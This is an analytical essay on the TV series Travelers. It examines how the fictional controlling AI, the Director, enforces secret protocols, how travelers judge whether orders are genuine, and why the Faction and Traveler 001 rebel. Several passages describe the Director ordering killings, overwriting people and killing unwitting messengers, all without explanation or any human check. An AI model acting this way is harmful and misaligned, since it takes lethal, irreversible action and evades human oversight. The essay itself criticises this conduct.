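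The punishment then also falls on Traveler 4024, who has done nothing wrong but has to serve Donner's sentence of life in prison with a chance of parole. Protocol 5 requires 4024 to maintain the host's life, which means living in a cell. 4024 reports that the future has hardly improved since the deflection of Helios 685. Luca, a member of Hall's team, approaches 4024 in prison and hints that 4024 will lose faith in the Director over time. Protocol 6 is supposed to prevent conversations like this, in which two travelers from different teams talk about their doubts.

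Because overwriting reuses the body, it removes an opponent and supplies a loyal agent at once. The Director does this again in "Traveler 0027", when it puts three programmers into captured members of the Faction to serve as judges in Grace's trial. The captives get no trial of their own. When one of the judges, Traveler 0029, proves to be a traitor, the Director overwrites him as well.

The Director doesn't treat every breach this way. Philip survived inventing a mission in "Aleksander", and MacLaren kept his life and his command after breaking Protocol 4. TV Tropes takes this as evidence that the leadership forgives people who break rules for messy human reasons. Metawitches suspects favouritism and thinks the Director saved Kat only because she was MacLaren's wife. The difference may be loyalty, since Donner and 0029 had turned against the programme while Philip and MacLaren had not.

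Travelers have to guess at the policy. When Hall lectures MacLaren in "Update", MacLaren points out that the Director let him put Hall in jail, so it must have agreed with him to some extent. Hall backs down and admits that everyone has to learn a lesson at some point. Both men treat the Director's failure to intervene as a sign of its judgment.

### Whom does the secrecy protect?

Some of these secrets clearly protect the timeline, because revealing them would change events or expose an agent. A historian who knew the date of his death might try to avoid it. A team that knew who its future hosts were might warn them, as Trevor tried to save the original Grace Day after seeing her name on a list.

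Protocol 2H goes further than this argument requires. Philip's teammates could know that he attends updates without learning what is in them. The best defence of total silence is that if they knew, they would press him for answers, and Philip has shown in "Aleksander" that he will break rules to save a stranger. But the silence also removes a check on the Director. In "Donner", the team discovered that history had changed when only three of Philip's five bets paid off. After an update his predictions are accurate again, so his teammates lose that warning, and he can't tell them what has changed.

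Grace defends Protocol 2 as a way to keep travelers obedient rather than to protect the timeline. TV Tropes paraphrases her as arguing that fully informed travelers would rebel en masse, but in the Metawitches transcript she predicts only that fear would paralyse them. Even so, she has a point, because hesitation gets people killed. When she halted all transfers for four hours, teams failed to prevent a train derailment in Germany and a terrorist attack in England. But ignorance is dangerous too. MacLaren testifies that because of Protocol 2 his team had never heard of the Faction when Grace first arrived, and TV Tropes attributes the travelers' unpreparedness for the Faction's plague to the same rule.

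The six ordinary protocols bind only the travelers. Neither they nor the special protocols require the Director to give reasons, report whether a mission worked or listen to objections. A traveler with doubts isn't supposed to raise them with another team. Donner took his case to the district attorney instead, and ended up before the Director's agents.

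## Why do the travelers obey, and how do they know an order is real?

Some travelers obey because they fear ending up like Donner, but most obey for reasons they bring from the future. Those reasons make them reliable but also easy to fool. An order usually reaches a traveler as one or two sentences from a stranger's child. A traveler who has learned not to ask why has to judge from those sentences alone whether the order came from the Director.

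### Why they obey

The travelers grew up under the Director. In "Grace", MacLaren's team learns that Traveler 0027 has rebooted it, taking it offline for a time. MacLaren protests that it has been "running every facet of our lives since long before I was born". Metawitches compares the team's shock to that of devout believers hearing that there is no God. Grace isn't shocked, because she helped write the program and is old enough to remember life without it.

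Later in the episode, the team gathers at the farm of Ellis, a programmer who has arrived in a farmer's body. He asks whether the future they left was already split between people loyal to the Director and people who wanted to make their own decisions. Marcy says no, because "that kind of division is what got us into trouble in the first place." She regards disagreement about who should rule as one of the causes of the collapse, so questioning the Director sounds to her like the start of another collapse.

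Travelers also take a vow, which Trevor leads before the asteroid mission in "Helios 685". Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 6* (2016) quotes them calling themselves "the last unbroken remnants" and promising "to undo the errors of our ancestors" and to make "the earth whole, the lost unlost", all "at peril of our own birth". The Internet Time Travel Database transcribes the opening as "the last and broken memories", but the rest is nearly identical. The peril to their birth is literal, because if the travelers prevent the collapse, their own parents may never meet. Bloom, the senior engineer on the asteroid mission, reminds the team of this when they are close to succeeding. People who have already accepted that they may never be born are less likely to refuse an order that might kill them.

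Neither transcription of the vow mentions the Director, although TV Tropes likens the vow to a group prayer to it. The travelers promise to repair the world, so they could disobey the Director without breaking the vow if they stopped believing that obedience was the best way to repair it.

Most travelers do believe it, largely because the Director seems to know everything. Each of them arrived in the present just as a stranger was about to die, and their missions depend on accidents and crimes that then happen on schedule. This is good evidence that the Director can read the past, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what will happen once somebody changes the past. Travelers tend to treat the two abilities as one. Metawitches argues that the Director is good at predicting asteroids and the behaviour of large groups, but makes mistakes when a plan depends on how one person will react.

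Fear is another reason travelers obey. In "001", Traveler 001 holds Kat hostage and demands that MacLaren record a confession that he is a time traveler. According to MetaFilter, Carly warns MacLaren that the Director will overwrite him through the camera before he can finish, but he is willing to confess anyway. In "Trevor", Trevor accepts being overwritten without being threatened. He has temporal aphasia, a brain disorder that freezes him for longer and longer periods, and he agrees with the Director that a healthy mind should have his body. His teammates cure him during an attack, with the lights and cameras off so that the Director can't intervene, and he is angry with them when he wakes.

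Grace, who knows the Director's code, may be the traveler with the most religious attitude toward it. A commenter on Doux Reviews calls her a kind of zealot and finds it ironic that in "Naomi" she mocks a father for turning to religion. Her faith differs from that of MacLaren, who finds it hard to imagine the Director being wrong. She trusts what she built enough to defy its orders for its own good.

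Travelers can also keep obeying after the Director is gone. In "Protocol Omega", the Director has abandoned this history and revoked every rule, yet Boyd still objects to the team making up its own missions, according to Metawitches.

### What a traveler can check

A typical order consists of a traveler's number and an instruction. If it comes from a child who could not have known the number, the traveler learns that the sender can reach into a mind from the future and knows whom to address, but not that the sender is the Director. This didn't matter while only the Director had the technology, and in "Grace" Philip still assumes that only the Director has it. When a newly arrived traveler tries to kill Grace, he insists that the Director must have sent the attacker, since nobody else can send travelers.

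Numbers are weak proof as well. People in the future use them as names, so anyone from there might know them.

Many orders arrive with even less support than this. Some come as notes, and others come from another traveler passing on a briefing or from a teammate who claims to have met a messenger. In those cases the team relies on someone's honesty. Afterwards, it can often see whether the expected event happened, but it seldom learns why the event mattered.

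### "Aleksander" and "Protocol 3"

Philip exploits this trust in "Aleksander". He is struggling with the deaths he knows about but is not allowed to prevent. At the funeral of Stephen, his host's best friend, Stephen's parents blame him for their son's overdose. He sends them some of his gambling winnings and starts phoning in anonymous tips to prevent other deaths. When a child messenger cancels the team's meeting with a new arrival, Philip asks the others to save the man who would have been the host, and they refuse.

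Philip notices a child playing outside the team's base and falsely tells the others that a messenger has brought a new mission. They are to rescue Aleksander Andrieko, a kidnapped Romanian boy, from a couple who are going to murder him. The team collect their weapons and drive to the couple's farm. Philip needs no technology to deceive them, because a messenger leaves nothing behind and teammates who weren't there have only his word for it.

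At the farm, Philip and Marcy dig up another child's body in the basement. Upstairs, MacLaren asks to meet the couple's son, and the boy tells him in Romanian that the couple kidnapped him. The Director then speaks through the boy, telling MacLaren that the team is off-mission and must abort, but not why Aleksander has to die. MacLaren accepts this at once. Fandom's *Aleksander* quotes his order to the others, "We're off mission. Stand down!"

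Philip stands in front of the boy and refuses to abandon him or the three children the couple will kill after him. In the shootout that follows, the kidnappers wound Philip, and MacLaren kills them. MacLaren asks Aleksander to lie about who was there, and tells his FBI partner that he found the house by following up the anonymous tips. The team has no way to discover that the mission is false, and finds out only because the Director intervenes. By then, MacLaren is already talking to the boy the order would have left to die.

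The Game of Nerds' *Travelers S3E3 Review Protocol 3* (2019) describes Philip as saving Aleksander when the Director "demanded his death". That phrase is closer to the events of "Protocol 3", two seasons later, when the Director orders the team to kill the boy themselves.

The second order arrives at night, names Philip and sets a deadline of 3 p.m. Philip takes an overdose of heroin, which Metawitches interprets as a suicide attempt. Trevor finds him unconscious, and Marcy revives him. MacLaren takes over the mission because he thinks the team is to blame for whatever has gone wrong, and Trevor insists on going with him.

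Philip wakes after the two men have left. He tells Carly and Marcy, "I know what he becomes, the things he grows up to do." When they doubt that anyone can know this while the timeline keeps changing, he breaks Protocol 2H by telling them about the secret historian updates.

MacLaren and Trevor pose as social workers and trace Aleksander through his school to a foster home. His mother has died, and he has moved from one bad home to another. His foster parents don't feed him enough, so he steals peanut butter from a diner and traps animals in the woods. When the diner's owner refuses to serve him, MacLaren punches the man. Aleksander then takes MacLaren into the woods, cooks him a rabbit and tells him about the fairies his mother said watch over children there. One of the traps has caught a coyote by mistake, and MacLaren shoots it to end its pain.

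Just before three, they bury the coyote. Aleksander says a prayer in Romanian and kneels at the grave with his back to MacLaren, who draws his gun and aims it at him. Before MacLaren can fire, the boy stands up and says, "Traveler 3468, mission abort."

The Director gives no reason this time either. MacLaren can't bear knowing that he would have shot the child, so he has his team erase the day from his memory. The next morning he suspects a memory wipe, follows his car's location data back to the woods and digs up the grave with his hands. His teammates catch up with him as he digs and tell him the truth. Carly reminds him that he was following orders, but for once this doesn't console him.

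Doux Reviews suspects that MacLaren did kill Aleksander and that the team invented the cancelled order to comfort him. That would fit a story about people rewriting MacLaren's memory, but the rest of the episode counts against it. The grave contains only the coyote, and Philip and Trevor discuss the file on Aleksander's new foster parents, one of whom speaks Romanian, when they have no one to deceive.

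Several explanations fit the Director's change of mind, but the Director doesn't confirm any of them. The travelers assume Aleksander's future improved because an adult had finally stood up for him. Philip had thought the mission was meant to teach him a lesson about disobedience, while Metawitches thinks the lesson was for MacLaren. A commenter on the Metawitches recap asks why the Director would delay the killing until three o'clock unless it wanted to see whether the boy could change, and compares the episode to the biblical story in which God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son and then stops him.

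Philip asks Trevor why they didn't get a mission to improve the boy's life. Trevor answers that perhaps they did. He says the Director "has to thread the needle on billions of possibilities", and it is "literally impossible for any of us to understand" the steps. Philip hates this answer. Trevor replies that he can't argue with the results.

Trevor may be right about the complexity, but his argument would have worked just as well if MacLaren had fired. Aleksander's death would then have been the step nobody could understand, and the absence of a future killer the result. The episode also gives a simpler explanation for Aleksander's troubles. The team rescued him from the kidnappers, told him to lie and never checked on him again.

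### "Bishop"

In "Bishop" the Director explains the mission in stages, and MacLaren hears the worst part when he can no longer back out. He finds a sealed black case the size of a paperback in his car, with a note telling him to keep it with him at all times. Philip can't work out what is inside. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 9* (2017) recounts that Traveler 3112 later unlocks MacLaren's car remotely and gets in. Her host was the cabinet secretary's wife, and she is on her way to the funeral of the secretary, whom she pushed to his death. She tells MacLaren to catch a flight that afternoon and sit next to Congressman Bishop. The case will open during the flight, when he will learn what it is for.

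She doesn't tell him that the plane will crash. His team finds out when Carly looks up the flight number and Philip recognises it. According to the historical record, everyone on board dies.

Kat is on the plane too. Jeff has told her that MacLaren, her husband, is having an affair with Carly, and she has followed him to catch him. When batteries in the cargo hold catch fire, the case opens, and Philip explains over the team's communication link that it generates a protective field for two people, MacLaren and Bishop. The team can't extend the field to a third person, but Philip knows that the tail section survived the original crash. MacLaren puts Kat in the field with Bishop and climbs into the tail. A flight attendant relays a message from the Director telling him to stay on mission, and he ignores it.

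MacLaren disobeys only for the sake of Kat, the one person on board he loves. He gives up his own protection for her but accepts that the other passengers will die, as the order requires.

Kat and Bishop both survive. A traveler immediately overwrites Bishop, so the mission had protected the congressman only to preserve his body for that traveler. A traveler medical team saves MacLaren from massive injuries with microscopic machines and a new heart, which Trevor grows for him in a painful procedure. Kat has seen the travelers introduce themselves to the new Bishop, so the team sedates her and gives her a drug to make her forget the day. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 10* (2017) adds that Philip and Trevor pour away several bottles of wine so that she will blame the gap in her memory on drink.

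The secrecy was practical, since MacLaren might have warned the airline or kept his wife at home if he had known about the crash in advance. But it also kept him from planning for the possibility that she would follow him.

Metawitches concludes that the Director doesn't really mind improvisation, noting that it sent MacLaren one message "for form's sake" and had paramedics ready for him. But the traveler who arrives in Bishop says that he expected paramedics to meet him, so the Director probably intended them for Bishop and changed its plan after MacLaren gave up his place. MacLaren has broken a direct order and kept his command, and he doesn't know whether the Director had allowed for his choice or only repaired the damage afterward.

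### "11:27"

By the second season, Bishop's new traveler is campaigning against Galston, a large agricultural company. He was supposed to have a long mission, but his host has an incurable heart condition, so the Director decides to make use of his death. In Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 4* (2017), he gets into MacLaren's car and says that MacLaren's team is going to assassinate him. Carly will shoot him during a speech, a few hours before Congress votes on a bill that would let Galston sell a new seed without safety tests. His death should make him a martyr and turn people against the company.

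Also at 11:27 a.m., a bomb is supposed to destroy the laboratory where Galston keeps the seed. The noise will cover Carly's shot and give her time to escape. The bomber is Abby Paris, a Galston intern who tried to report the company's violations internally and failed. She doesn't know about travelers. Carly poses as Abby to buy the bomb that Abby ordered, and Trevor, posing as the seller, gives Abby a different one and warns her not to take it through a metal detector. Metawitches infers that a metal detector stopped her attack in the original history.

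The team knows more than usual about the purpose of this mission. Abby tells Trevor that the seed would strip nutrients from the soil. Philip finds that it is related to kudzu, an invasive vine, and could choke all farmland within decades. But nobody explains why the bombing has to happen that day, or why these particular people have to die.

On the morning of the speech, Bishop complains that the Director is wasting his life and says he wishes he had never volunteered, but he obeys.

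Abby disobeys her order. She enters the building, changes her mind and runs back to the van, where she tells Trevor and Philip that meeting them has made her want to do things differently. The Director takes her over mid-sentence. She says, "Traveler 0115 complete the mission in place of Abigail Paris immediately," and dies. Trevor punches the van, picks up the bomb and goes in, though Philip has told him there isn't enough time left to get out. MetaFilter gives the same sequence of events.

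The bomb doesn't go off because Philip has disarmed it remotely. Bishop starts having a heart attack while speaking on the steps. MacLaren considers letting it kill him, but a natural death wouldn't make him a martyr, so he tells Carly to shoot. Without the explosion to distract the police, she escapes only because the officer who finds her is Boyd.

Back at the base, Philip argues that the plan was bad. Rival companies are weeks away from producing a similar seed, and he doesn't believe Bishop's death will inspire anyone. They could erase Galston's files or plant another bomb without losing one of their own. MacLaren and Carly are furious that he put her at risk. Philip asks them to look him in the eye and say he is the only one who has ever broken the rules, and nobody can. But MacLaren won't discuss the alternatives and says the team will carry them out if the Director orders them to.

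That evening, Marcy and Carly see an explosion in the direction of the laboratory. Someone else has finished the mission. This supports Philip's argument that the Director didn't need Trevor in particular, and Metawitches finds it senseless to sacrifice a talented engineer to deliver a bomb that anyone could carry. But Philip also thought the bombing could wait, and the Director evidently disagreed. The episode never reveals who planted the second bomb or whether that person survived, so a stranger may have died in place of Philip's friend.

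The Director next contacts Philip the same night, using his girlfriend's little sister as a messenger. She walks into the bedroom, tells him to memorize a long biochemical formula, and recites it. The formula is for an antiviral drug, and the Faction later exploits his trust by altering it.

### The conflicting orders in "Grace"

Philip defends his conduct in "11:27" partly by citing an order Carly was once given to kill MacLaren. She received it in "Grace", the first-season finale, when the travelers first have to choose between orders that can't all be genuine.

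Ellis has spent the episode assembling a quantum frame in his barn from parts that teams have been building for months. He believes the Director wants a place to escape to if the Faction attacks it. But Grace has just rebooted the Director, and the Faction may be able to send its own messages, though nobody knows when it might have started.

| Recipient | Order | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it |
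|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis | Build a quantum frame | He says the Director gave it to him personally, before the reboot | Grace says the Director was already vulnerable to the Faction |
| Boyd and Carly | Kill MacLaren | The Director does order killings | MacLaren is one of its most loyal agents |
| Trevor | Destroy the frame (by text) | It addresses him as 0115 | The Director rarely uses texts, and almost anyone can send one |
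| MacLaren | Destroy the frame (through Ellis) | The sender can take over a mind, and the order matches Trevor's text | The Faction may have its own transfer system |

When the text arrives, Ellis says it could have come from Trevor's girlfriend. Trevor replies that she doesn't call him 0115. Grace decides that the Faction sent it because the Faction must know about the frame. Trevor suggests that the Director is back online, knows what Grace did and is using the only channel it has. Nothing in the text shows who sent it, so each explanation depends on what the speaker already believes about Grace's reboot. Trevor eventually picks up an axe to destroy the frame, and Ellis threatens him with a shotgun.

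Boyd, meanwhile, has confronted MacLaren in a parking garage, where he talks her out of killing him by explaining what has happened in the future. They stage a gunfight in which she misses and he shoots her twice in her bulletproof vest. Carly says nothing about her own order until the team is in the barn and MacLaren is defending the Director. Then she points her gun at his face and asks whether he still thinks she should obey the order. According to Metawitches, he is suddenly less certain that the Director knows everything.

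MacLaren survives because both women know him and can talk to him. The order itself wouldn't have shown that it was forged, because the Director had already ordered the cabinet secretary's murder and executed Donner. The travelers know the real Director would send a shocking order, so they can't treat one as evidence of forgery.

The argument over the frame ends with another message. An alarm warns that someone is approaching the farm, and Ellis shoots at Trevor, hitting both him and Grace, who jumps between them. Grace tells Ellis to switch off the field that blocks outside signals so that the Director can help. He does, and someone takes him over and says through him, "Traveler 3468. Mission abort. Destroy the quantum frame immediately." Delivering the message kills Ellis. MacLaren grabs the axe, but the FBI bursts in before he can use it.

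Two orders that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they come from independent sources. If the Faction could both send the text and take over Ellis, the second message added no evidence. Metawitches guesses that the Faction ordered MacLaren's death and that the Director sent both orders to destroy the frame. The second season supports at least the part about the frame. The Faction had stored its members' minds in it and used it to bring many of its own people into the present, so the Director had good reason to want it destroyed. MacLaren was probably right to reach for the axe, but he had no good way of knowing that.

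The Faction's arrivals soon fool the team. In "Ave Machina", someone sets a bomb that is about to kill a group of people, and travelers then arrive in their bodies, apparently because those people were going to die anyway. The team finds this reasoning odd. TV Tropes notes that nobody wants to question a success, so they assume the Director was desperate and bent its own rules. The Director wasn't in charge at the time. The team had noticed a clue that might have exposed an impostor, but they explained it away because they were used to not understanding the Director.

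### Simon's machine

Simon, Traveler 004, served an impostor for far longer. He helped develop the technology for transferring minds, and the Director sent him back early in the programme to set up the travelers' communications. His host then developed schizophrenia and ended up in an institution. Traveler 001, living under his host's name, Vincent Ingram, found Simon there and told him that the Director wanted him to build a transfer machine in the present. Simon believed him, but the machine was actually meant to let 001 switch bodies whenever the Director came close to finding him.

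While it was unfinished, 001 tested it on people. One of them was the original Marcy Warton, a nurse, and the test caused the brain damage that later nearly killed the team's medic. In The Televixen's *Brad Wright Talks Travelers Season 2 Finale Reveals*, Wright admitted that the connection is "a bit of coincidence", but said it explained why Marcy had no records. Someone must have erased them, and he decided it was 001. So an order the Director never gave led to the gap in its information about Marcy, which David's invented profile then filled.

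Simon's illness made him easier to deceive. Wright confirmed that in the episode "001" the Vincent who talks to Simon in the laboratory is a hallucination, although Simon really is preparing the machine. By that stage 001 doesn't have to be present to give him instructions. But illness doesn't fully explain the deception, because MacLaren's team had believed Philip's story about a messenger just as readily. In both cases a real traveler described a plausible task to people who were used to getting missions without being told why.

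Simon could have learned the truth by asking the Director or checking with other travelers, but travelers normally can't ask the Director, and Protocol 6 discourages checking with each other. He might also have asked why the Director needed a machine in the present when it could already send minds anywhere there, but he had learned not to expect answers to such questions. At the start of the third season, 001 has moved into the body of his therapist, Katrina Perrow, and still claims to speak for the Director. In "Ilsa", Metawitches recounts, 001 tells Simon to close his eyes for one more surprise "from the Director".

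## Why do the Faction and Traveler 001 rebel?

The impostors who exploit the travelers' obedience come from two separate rebellions. The Faction is a movement in the future that wants people to govern instead of the Director. Traveler 001 is a man who refused to die when he was scheduled to. They join forces only in the third season, but the series makes them easy to confuse. *But Why Tho* complained that in the second season, characters talk about stopping the Faction when 001 is doing everything.

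### How the future split

The team first hears of an opposition in "Marcy". Ellis has come to the present to hide code that, according to MetaFilter, a faction in the future wants to use to topple the Director. The next episode, "Grace", shows where the faction came from. In the history Ellis remembers, Shelter 41 never collapsed, and its people founded an underground movement against the Director.

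Ellis sums up the Faction's belief as "decisions should be made by people, not a machine." The Travelers Wiki attributes those words to Grace, but the transcript in Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 12 Grace Recap* (2017) attributes them to Ellis. Both are programmers who worked on the Director, so the best-known statement of the Faction's belief comes from an opponent of the Faction, whichever of them said it.

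The Faction's founders survived to oppose the Director only because its programme saved them. MacLaren remembers a world loyal to the Director, but the people of Shelter 41 were dead in it. Their lives still aren't good. Metawitches says people in the future make no decisions and can only wait and eat gruel, and thinks the Faction became popular by giving them a chance to make a difference.

Nobody in the series identifies the change that saved the shelter. After the first season, both the Travelers Wiki and Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Analysis and Speculation* argued that it must have come before the travelers deflected the asteroid, because the Faction had already kidnapped the team one episode earlier, in "Room 101". Metawitches considered whether the change was preventing an antimatter explosion, which saved 11,000 lives, but favored the rescue of Aleksander, who had learned that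 the Director would let a child die.

Grace's claim about the kidnapping was wrong, as "Jacob" reveals that 001 was responsible. But there is still reason to date the split early. In "Helios 685", before anyone has fired at the asteroid, the engineer Bloom says that the future is no longer as united as it was.

### The case against the Director

In the second season, the Faction's main advocate is Jenny, an agent who became Philip's girlfriend while supposedly helping him off heroin. The team captures her, and Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 6* (2017) recounts her argument in "U235" that the loyal travelers proved they will do anything they think the Director tells them to when they built the quantum frame themselves. Her argument is strong because the team has just learned that it has been following the Faction's orders for months.

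MacLaren replies that the Faction overwrites innocent people, and Marcy calls that murder. Jenny calls the loyalists' own practice opportunism. She doesn't think it is ethical to wait until people are about to die and then take their bodies.

The Faction also argues that the Grand Plan is failing. In "Grace", Philip says the plan seems only to have made things worse so far, and Carly asks, "How do we know they're not right?" Two seasons later, a historian named Kyle breaks Protocol 2 to tell Philip that the future still isn't getting better. MacLaren's team is so famous in that future that candidates for the programme study its missions, but they haven't helped enough.

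The Faction concludes from this that small changes are a waste of time. Jenny says overpopulation is the greatest threat to the twenty-first century and that the Director "wasn't capable of seeing the natural solution." In "Philip", another agent, Dawn, asks what would happen if "one mass culling, right at the turning point" changed everything for the better. The collapse will kill most of humanity anyway. The Faction reasons that if killing some people earlier would save the rest, refusing to do it means more people die.

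### Dawn's offer

Dawn makes a much more appealing argument in the same episode. At the historians' update, the Director let one of them die and replaced him, and the Faction kidnapped Philip and the others. Dawn brings Philip a sandwich in his cell and asks him to join her side. He says that the Director isn't giving up. She replies that it will overwrite him as soon as he is no longer viable, as it did with the dead historian, and Philip has no answer.

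Meanwhile Hall, who has spent years on the Director's missions, is dying at the team's base. In a hallucination he asks whether the Director will really let him die after all the time he has put in, and the Director lets him die.

Dawn then puts Philip in a cell with Kyle, the historian on Hall's team, whose host was Trevor's school friend. Kyle tells Philip that he has given the Faction a TELL so it can prove its good intentions. Dawn returns with a tablet, and they watch someone pull a man out of the path of a car at the last second. The Director would have let the man die or used his body as a host. Dawn says that historians who work with the Faction "don't have to carry the burden," because they can act on what they know.

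The offer suits Philip especially well because he once covered a wall with the names of people he wasn't allowed to save. Kyle also reminds him of Aleksander and says that a lot of people agree with what Philip did. Philip answers that he created a monster. This is a weak reply, since the Director has by then called off Aleksander's killing, apparently because the boy's future has improved.

The rescue proves that the Faction can use a historian's knowledge to save a life, but not that doing this regularly would improve the future. Each rescue also makes the historians' knowledge less accurate, so they would need more updates, which only the Director can provide.

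Dawn backs the offer with a threat, saying that the Faction can force the historians to talk but would prefer them to do it willingly. Kyle only appears to be a wavering prisoner. Trevor connects Hall's brain to a device that displays his memories, which show that Kyle shot him while Luca, his closest friend, stood by.

Luca's defection is easier to understand. When he and Hall went looking for Kyle, Hall told him that Protocol 3 no longer protected Faction members and that he should shoot to kill. Luca said, "You'd do the same in their place," and wanted to talk to them first.

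MacLaren's team uses Hall's memories to find the building, a former juvenile detention centre. Carly kills Luca and Kyle as they are about to shoot Philip, and the team rescues all the historians. Philip corners Dawn and tells her he won't kill her, because she is going to face the Director. She asks whether that is "somehow different." Moments later, she tries to stop another member of the Faction from shooting him, then escapes. Dawn seems to mean what she says about working together, even though the people around her are ready to kill anyone who refuses.

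### The plague

By the time Dawn makes her offer, Philip has seen what the Faction means by a culling, because it used him to start a plague in "Jenny".

Grace's reboot of the Director ended the Faction's ability to send minds through time. In its last moment of control, the Faction sent thousands of its members into the quantum frame and then shut down the reactor that powered the Director. After that it could send only messages. According to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 5* (2017), when Jenny explains this, Philip realises that every mission since the reboot has been for the Faction. That would include the killing of Bishop and the bombing in "11:27", although the team thought the Director had ordered both. It also includes the message in which a little girl recited a drug formula to Philip.

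The Faction needs a historian to memorise the formula because incoming messages cause static on recording devices. Jenny drugs Philip and has him write it out. Derek, a traveler doctor, uses it to make what he believes is an antiviral drug.

A flu that killed 70,000 people in the original history is spreading. The team thinks its mission is to save three of them, a flight attendant, a personal trainer and a travel blogger. MetaFilter's thread on the episode, *Travelers: Jenny*, describes how the team doses all three. Marcy gives the flight attendant an injection at a medical checkup, Philip spikes the trainer's water during a workout, and MacLaren jabs the blogger in a yoga class and blames a bee. The drug turns the flu into a new and far deadlier virus, which the three can spread widely because their jobs bring them into contact with many people. The travelers have also taken the drug, so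 they spread the virus too.

People carry the virus for ten days before they feel ill, and each infects about two others. Marcy estimates that four million people already have it and that ten million will by the next day. Jenny says that the Faction engineered it "to preserve 70% of the population." Philip points out that this means murdering over two billion people. Jenny answers with the Director's own Protocol 1, "The mission comes first."

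Jenny expects to be one of the dead. She has taken an overdose to escape the virus, not out of guilt, because it keeps its victims alive and suffering for as long as possible so that they can infect others. Metawitches suspects that she also wanted the team to bring her into its base, where she could demoralise everyone. A MetaFilter commenter found it absurd that a woman who had just survived an overdose would deliver such a tidy explanation. The explanation is convenient for the writers, but the next episode confirms its main points.

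Carly hopes that the Director, once restored, can send someone back to before the outbreak. Philip explains that it can't, because no one can be sent back past the latest arrival. Messages count as arrivals, and the Faction has been sending them throughout.

The only option left is to get the Director working again so it can design a cure. It had already set up a team to refine uranium, because the Grand Plan was taking longer than expected and the Director would need more fuel. Grace wants to leave some of the uranium where the Director will one day stand. But the Faction has taken over the body of Forbes, MacLaren's FBI partner, who gets to the refinery first, kills the workers and steals the uranium.

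The team lets Jenny overhear a plan to take plutonium from a naval base instead. Faction members follow the team into a Canadian mine and seize the warhead, which contains only conventional explosives. Carly detonates it by remote control. In another tunnel, Trevor hides a device with a beacon and a small power source. Centuries later, loyalists find the device and use it to run the Director for three seconds. In that time, the Director takes back its reactor, locks out the Faction and designs the cure. It also overwrites Forbes and Jenny. According to MetaFilter, Jenny screams as it happens.

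### The attack on the archives

The Faction keeps the stolen uranium and uses it in "David" to attack the archives. MacLaren estimates there is enough for four or five bombs, according to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 9* (2019). The explosions destroy every archive outside the United States, including the one in Shanghai. Philip has seen a projection of another timeline in which the bombs went off in a different order, and MacLaren concludes that one of the bombs must be in Seattle.

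The bomb is in the vault at the roller rink, where the Faction has shot David and left him for dead. Marcy arrives with 31 minutes left on the countdown but can't get in. She wakes David by pounding on the door and speaks to him through a communication device she had implanted in him without telling him. When he hears a voice in his head, he assumes he is dying. He disarms the bomb, but the radiation kills him.

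The attack blinds the Director almost everywhere, but it also undermines Dawn's offer to Philip. She wanted to use historical knowledge to save lives, and the archives were the main source of new knowledge. In the finale, Russia and China blame the United States for the explosions on their territory and prepare to retaliate. Nuclear war was one of the causes of the original collapse, so the Faction has brought closer the future it wanted to prevent.

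### Do these acts refute the Faction?

The Director stopped the plague, so nobody learned whether it would have saved the future. But there are good reasons to doubt that it would have, and they count heavily against the claim that harsher action works better. Metawitches argues that sudden mass death would leave power vacuums and could start wars, and that grieving survivors might have more children, partly undoing the reduction. The Faction would also have struggled to predict the result, because it had just shut down the only machine that could track changes to history and was about to make a bigger change than any traveler team had ever attempted.

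The claim that people should govern themselves is harder to refute this way, because the plague violates it by giving the two billion people no say. Jenny answers that twenty-first-century lives don't matter because everyone living now is already dead in her time. If she is right, self-government applies only to people born late enough to join the Faction. Someone who really believed in self-government would have to condemn the plague, so the Faction's crimes are no reason to abandon the belief.

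A loyalist might reply that mass murder is what to expect when people take power back from the Director. Marcy already believes that this kind of division caused the collapse. But in "U235", loyal travelers also govern themselves quite well without orders, even though they have no practice. Philip wants to share everything the team knows with other teams, Derek decides for himself who should get scarce medical nanites, and the team invents the trick in the mine.

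The travelers don't cure anyone, however. Grace programs nanites to attack the virus, but the Faction has anticipated this, and the treatment nearly suffocates Jenny. The travelers need the Director for the cure, although they chose the goal and made the plan themselves. That suggests an arrangement neither side proposes, in which people decide what to do and the machine works out how.

Loyal travelers find it hard to separate the Faction's independence from its violence. In the finale, Boyd objects to choosing their own missions because it "would make us no different than the Faction," according to Metawitches. MacLaren isn't proposing to kill people on the scale of the plague, but Boyd has learned to think of acting without orders as the offence.

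The complaint that the Grand Plan is failing has more support. Traveler 4024, who was loyal to the Director, said much the same in "Donner". The Director's eventual decision to give up is weaker evidence, because it comes after the Faction has destroyed most of the archives.

### Traveler 001

Traveler 001 rebelled without any of these arguments in mind. He was the first person to travel back in time, and his mission was to prove that it could be done. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 1* (2017) recounts the story he tells his therapist in "Ave Machina". On 11 September 2001, he was to arrive in the body of Anthony Corrigan, a stockbroker in the World Trade Center, email a confirmation to the future and die when the tower fell. According to Microsoft's synopsis, he was to die to avoid affecting the timeline.

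According to the record, Corrigan was at his desk on a conference call. But his computer had frozen, and Vincent Ingram, an IT worker, was sitting there trying to fix it. 001 arrived in Ingram's body and couldn't send the email. He emptied Corrigan's safe, then warned the people in the office that they would die if they didn't follow him. Nobody followed, so he ran down the stairs alone from around the ninetieth floor and got far enough to survive the impact.

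Metawitches adds that Traveler 001 had been ill for half his life and had volunteered because he was dying. The new body gave him a chance to live, and he took it. The Faction did not exist at the time, and he had no quarrel with the Director about who should govern.

His resentment came later. He moved to the Pacific Northwest and used his knowledge of the future to make himself and a business partner, Oliver Norton, very rich. He married his assistant, Irene, and they had a son, Taylor. Then Irene sent a friend a photograph of him with the baby, which revealed his location. The Director tried to speak to him through her, and the message killed her. Later, Norton made a phone call in 001's office during an argument, and he too died delivering the Director's message to 001: "You're outside mission parameters. Self-termination required immediately."

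Traveler 001 is an unreliable witness. He tells the therapist that he didn't kill anyone, but leaves out that he was about to hit Norton with a heavy object. Even so, the Director killed two people who had never heard of it in order to reach one deserter. His fear of the Director is easy to understand, but it doesn't excuse what he did next.

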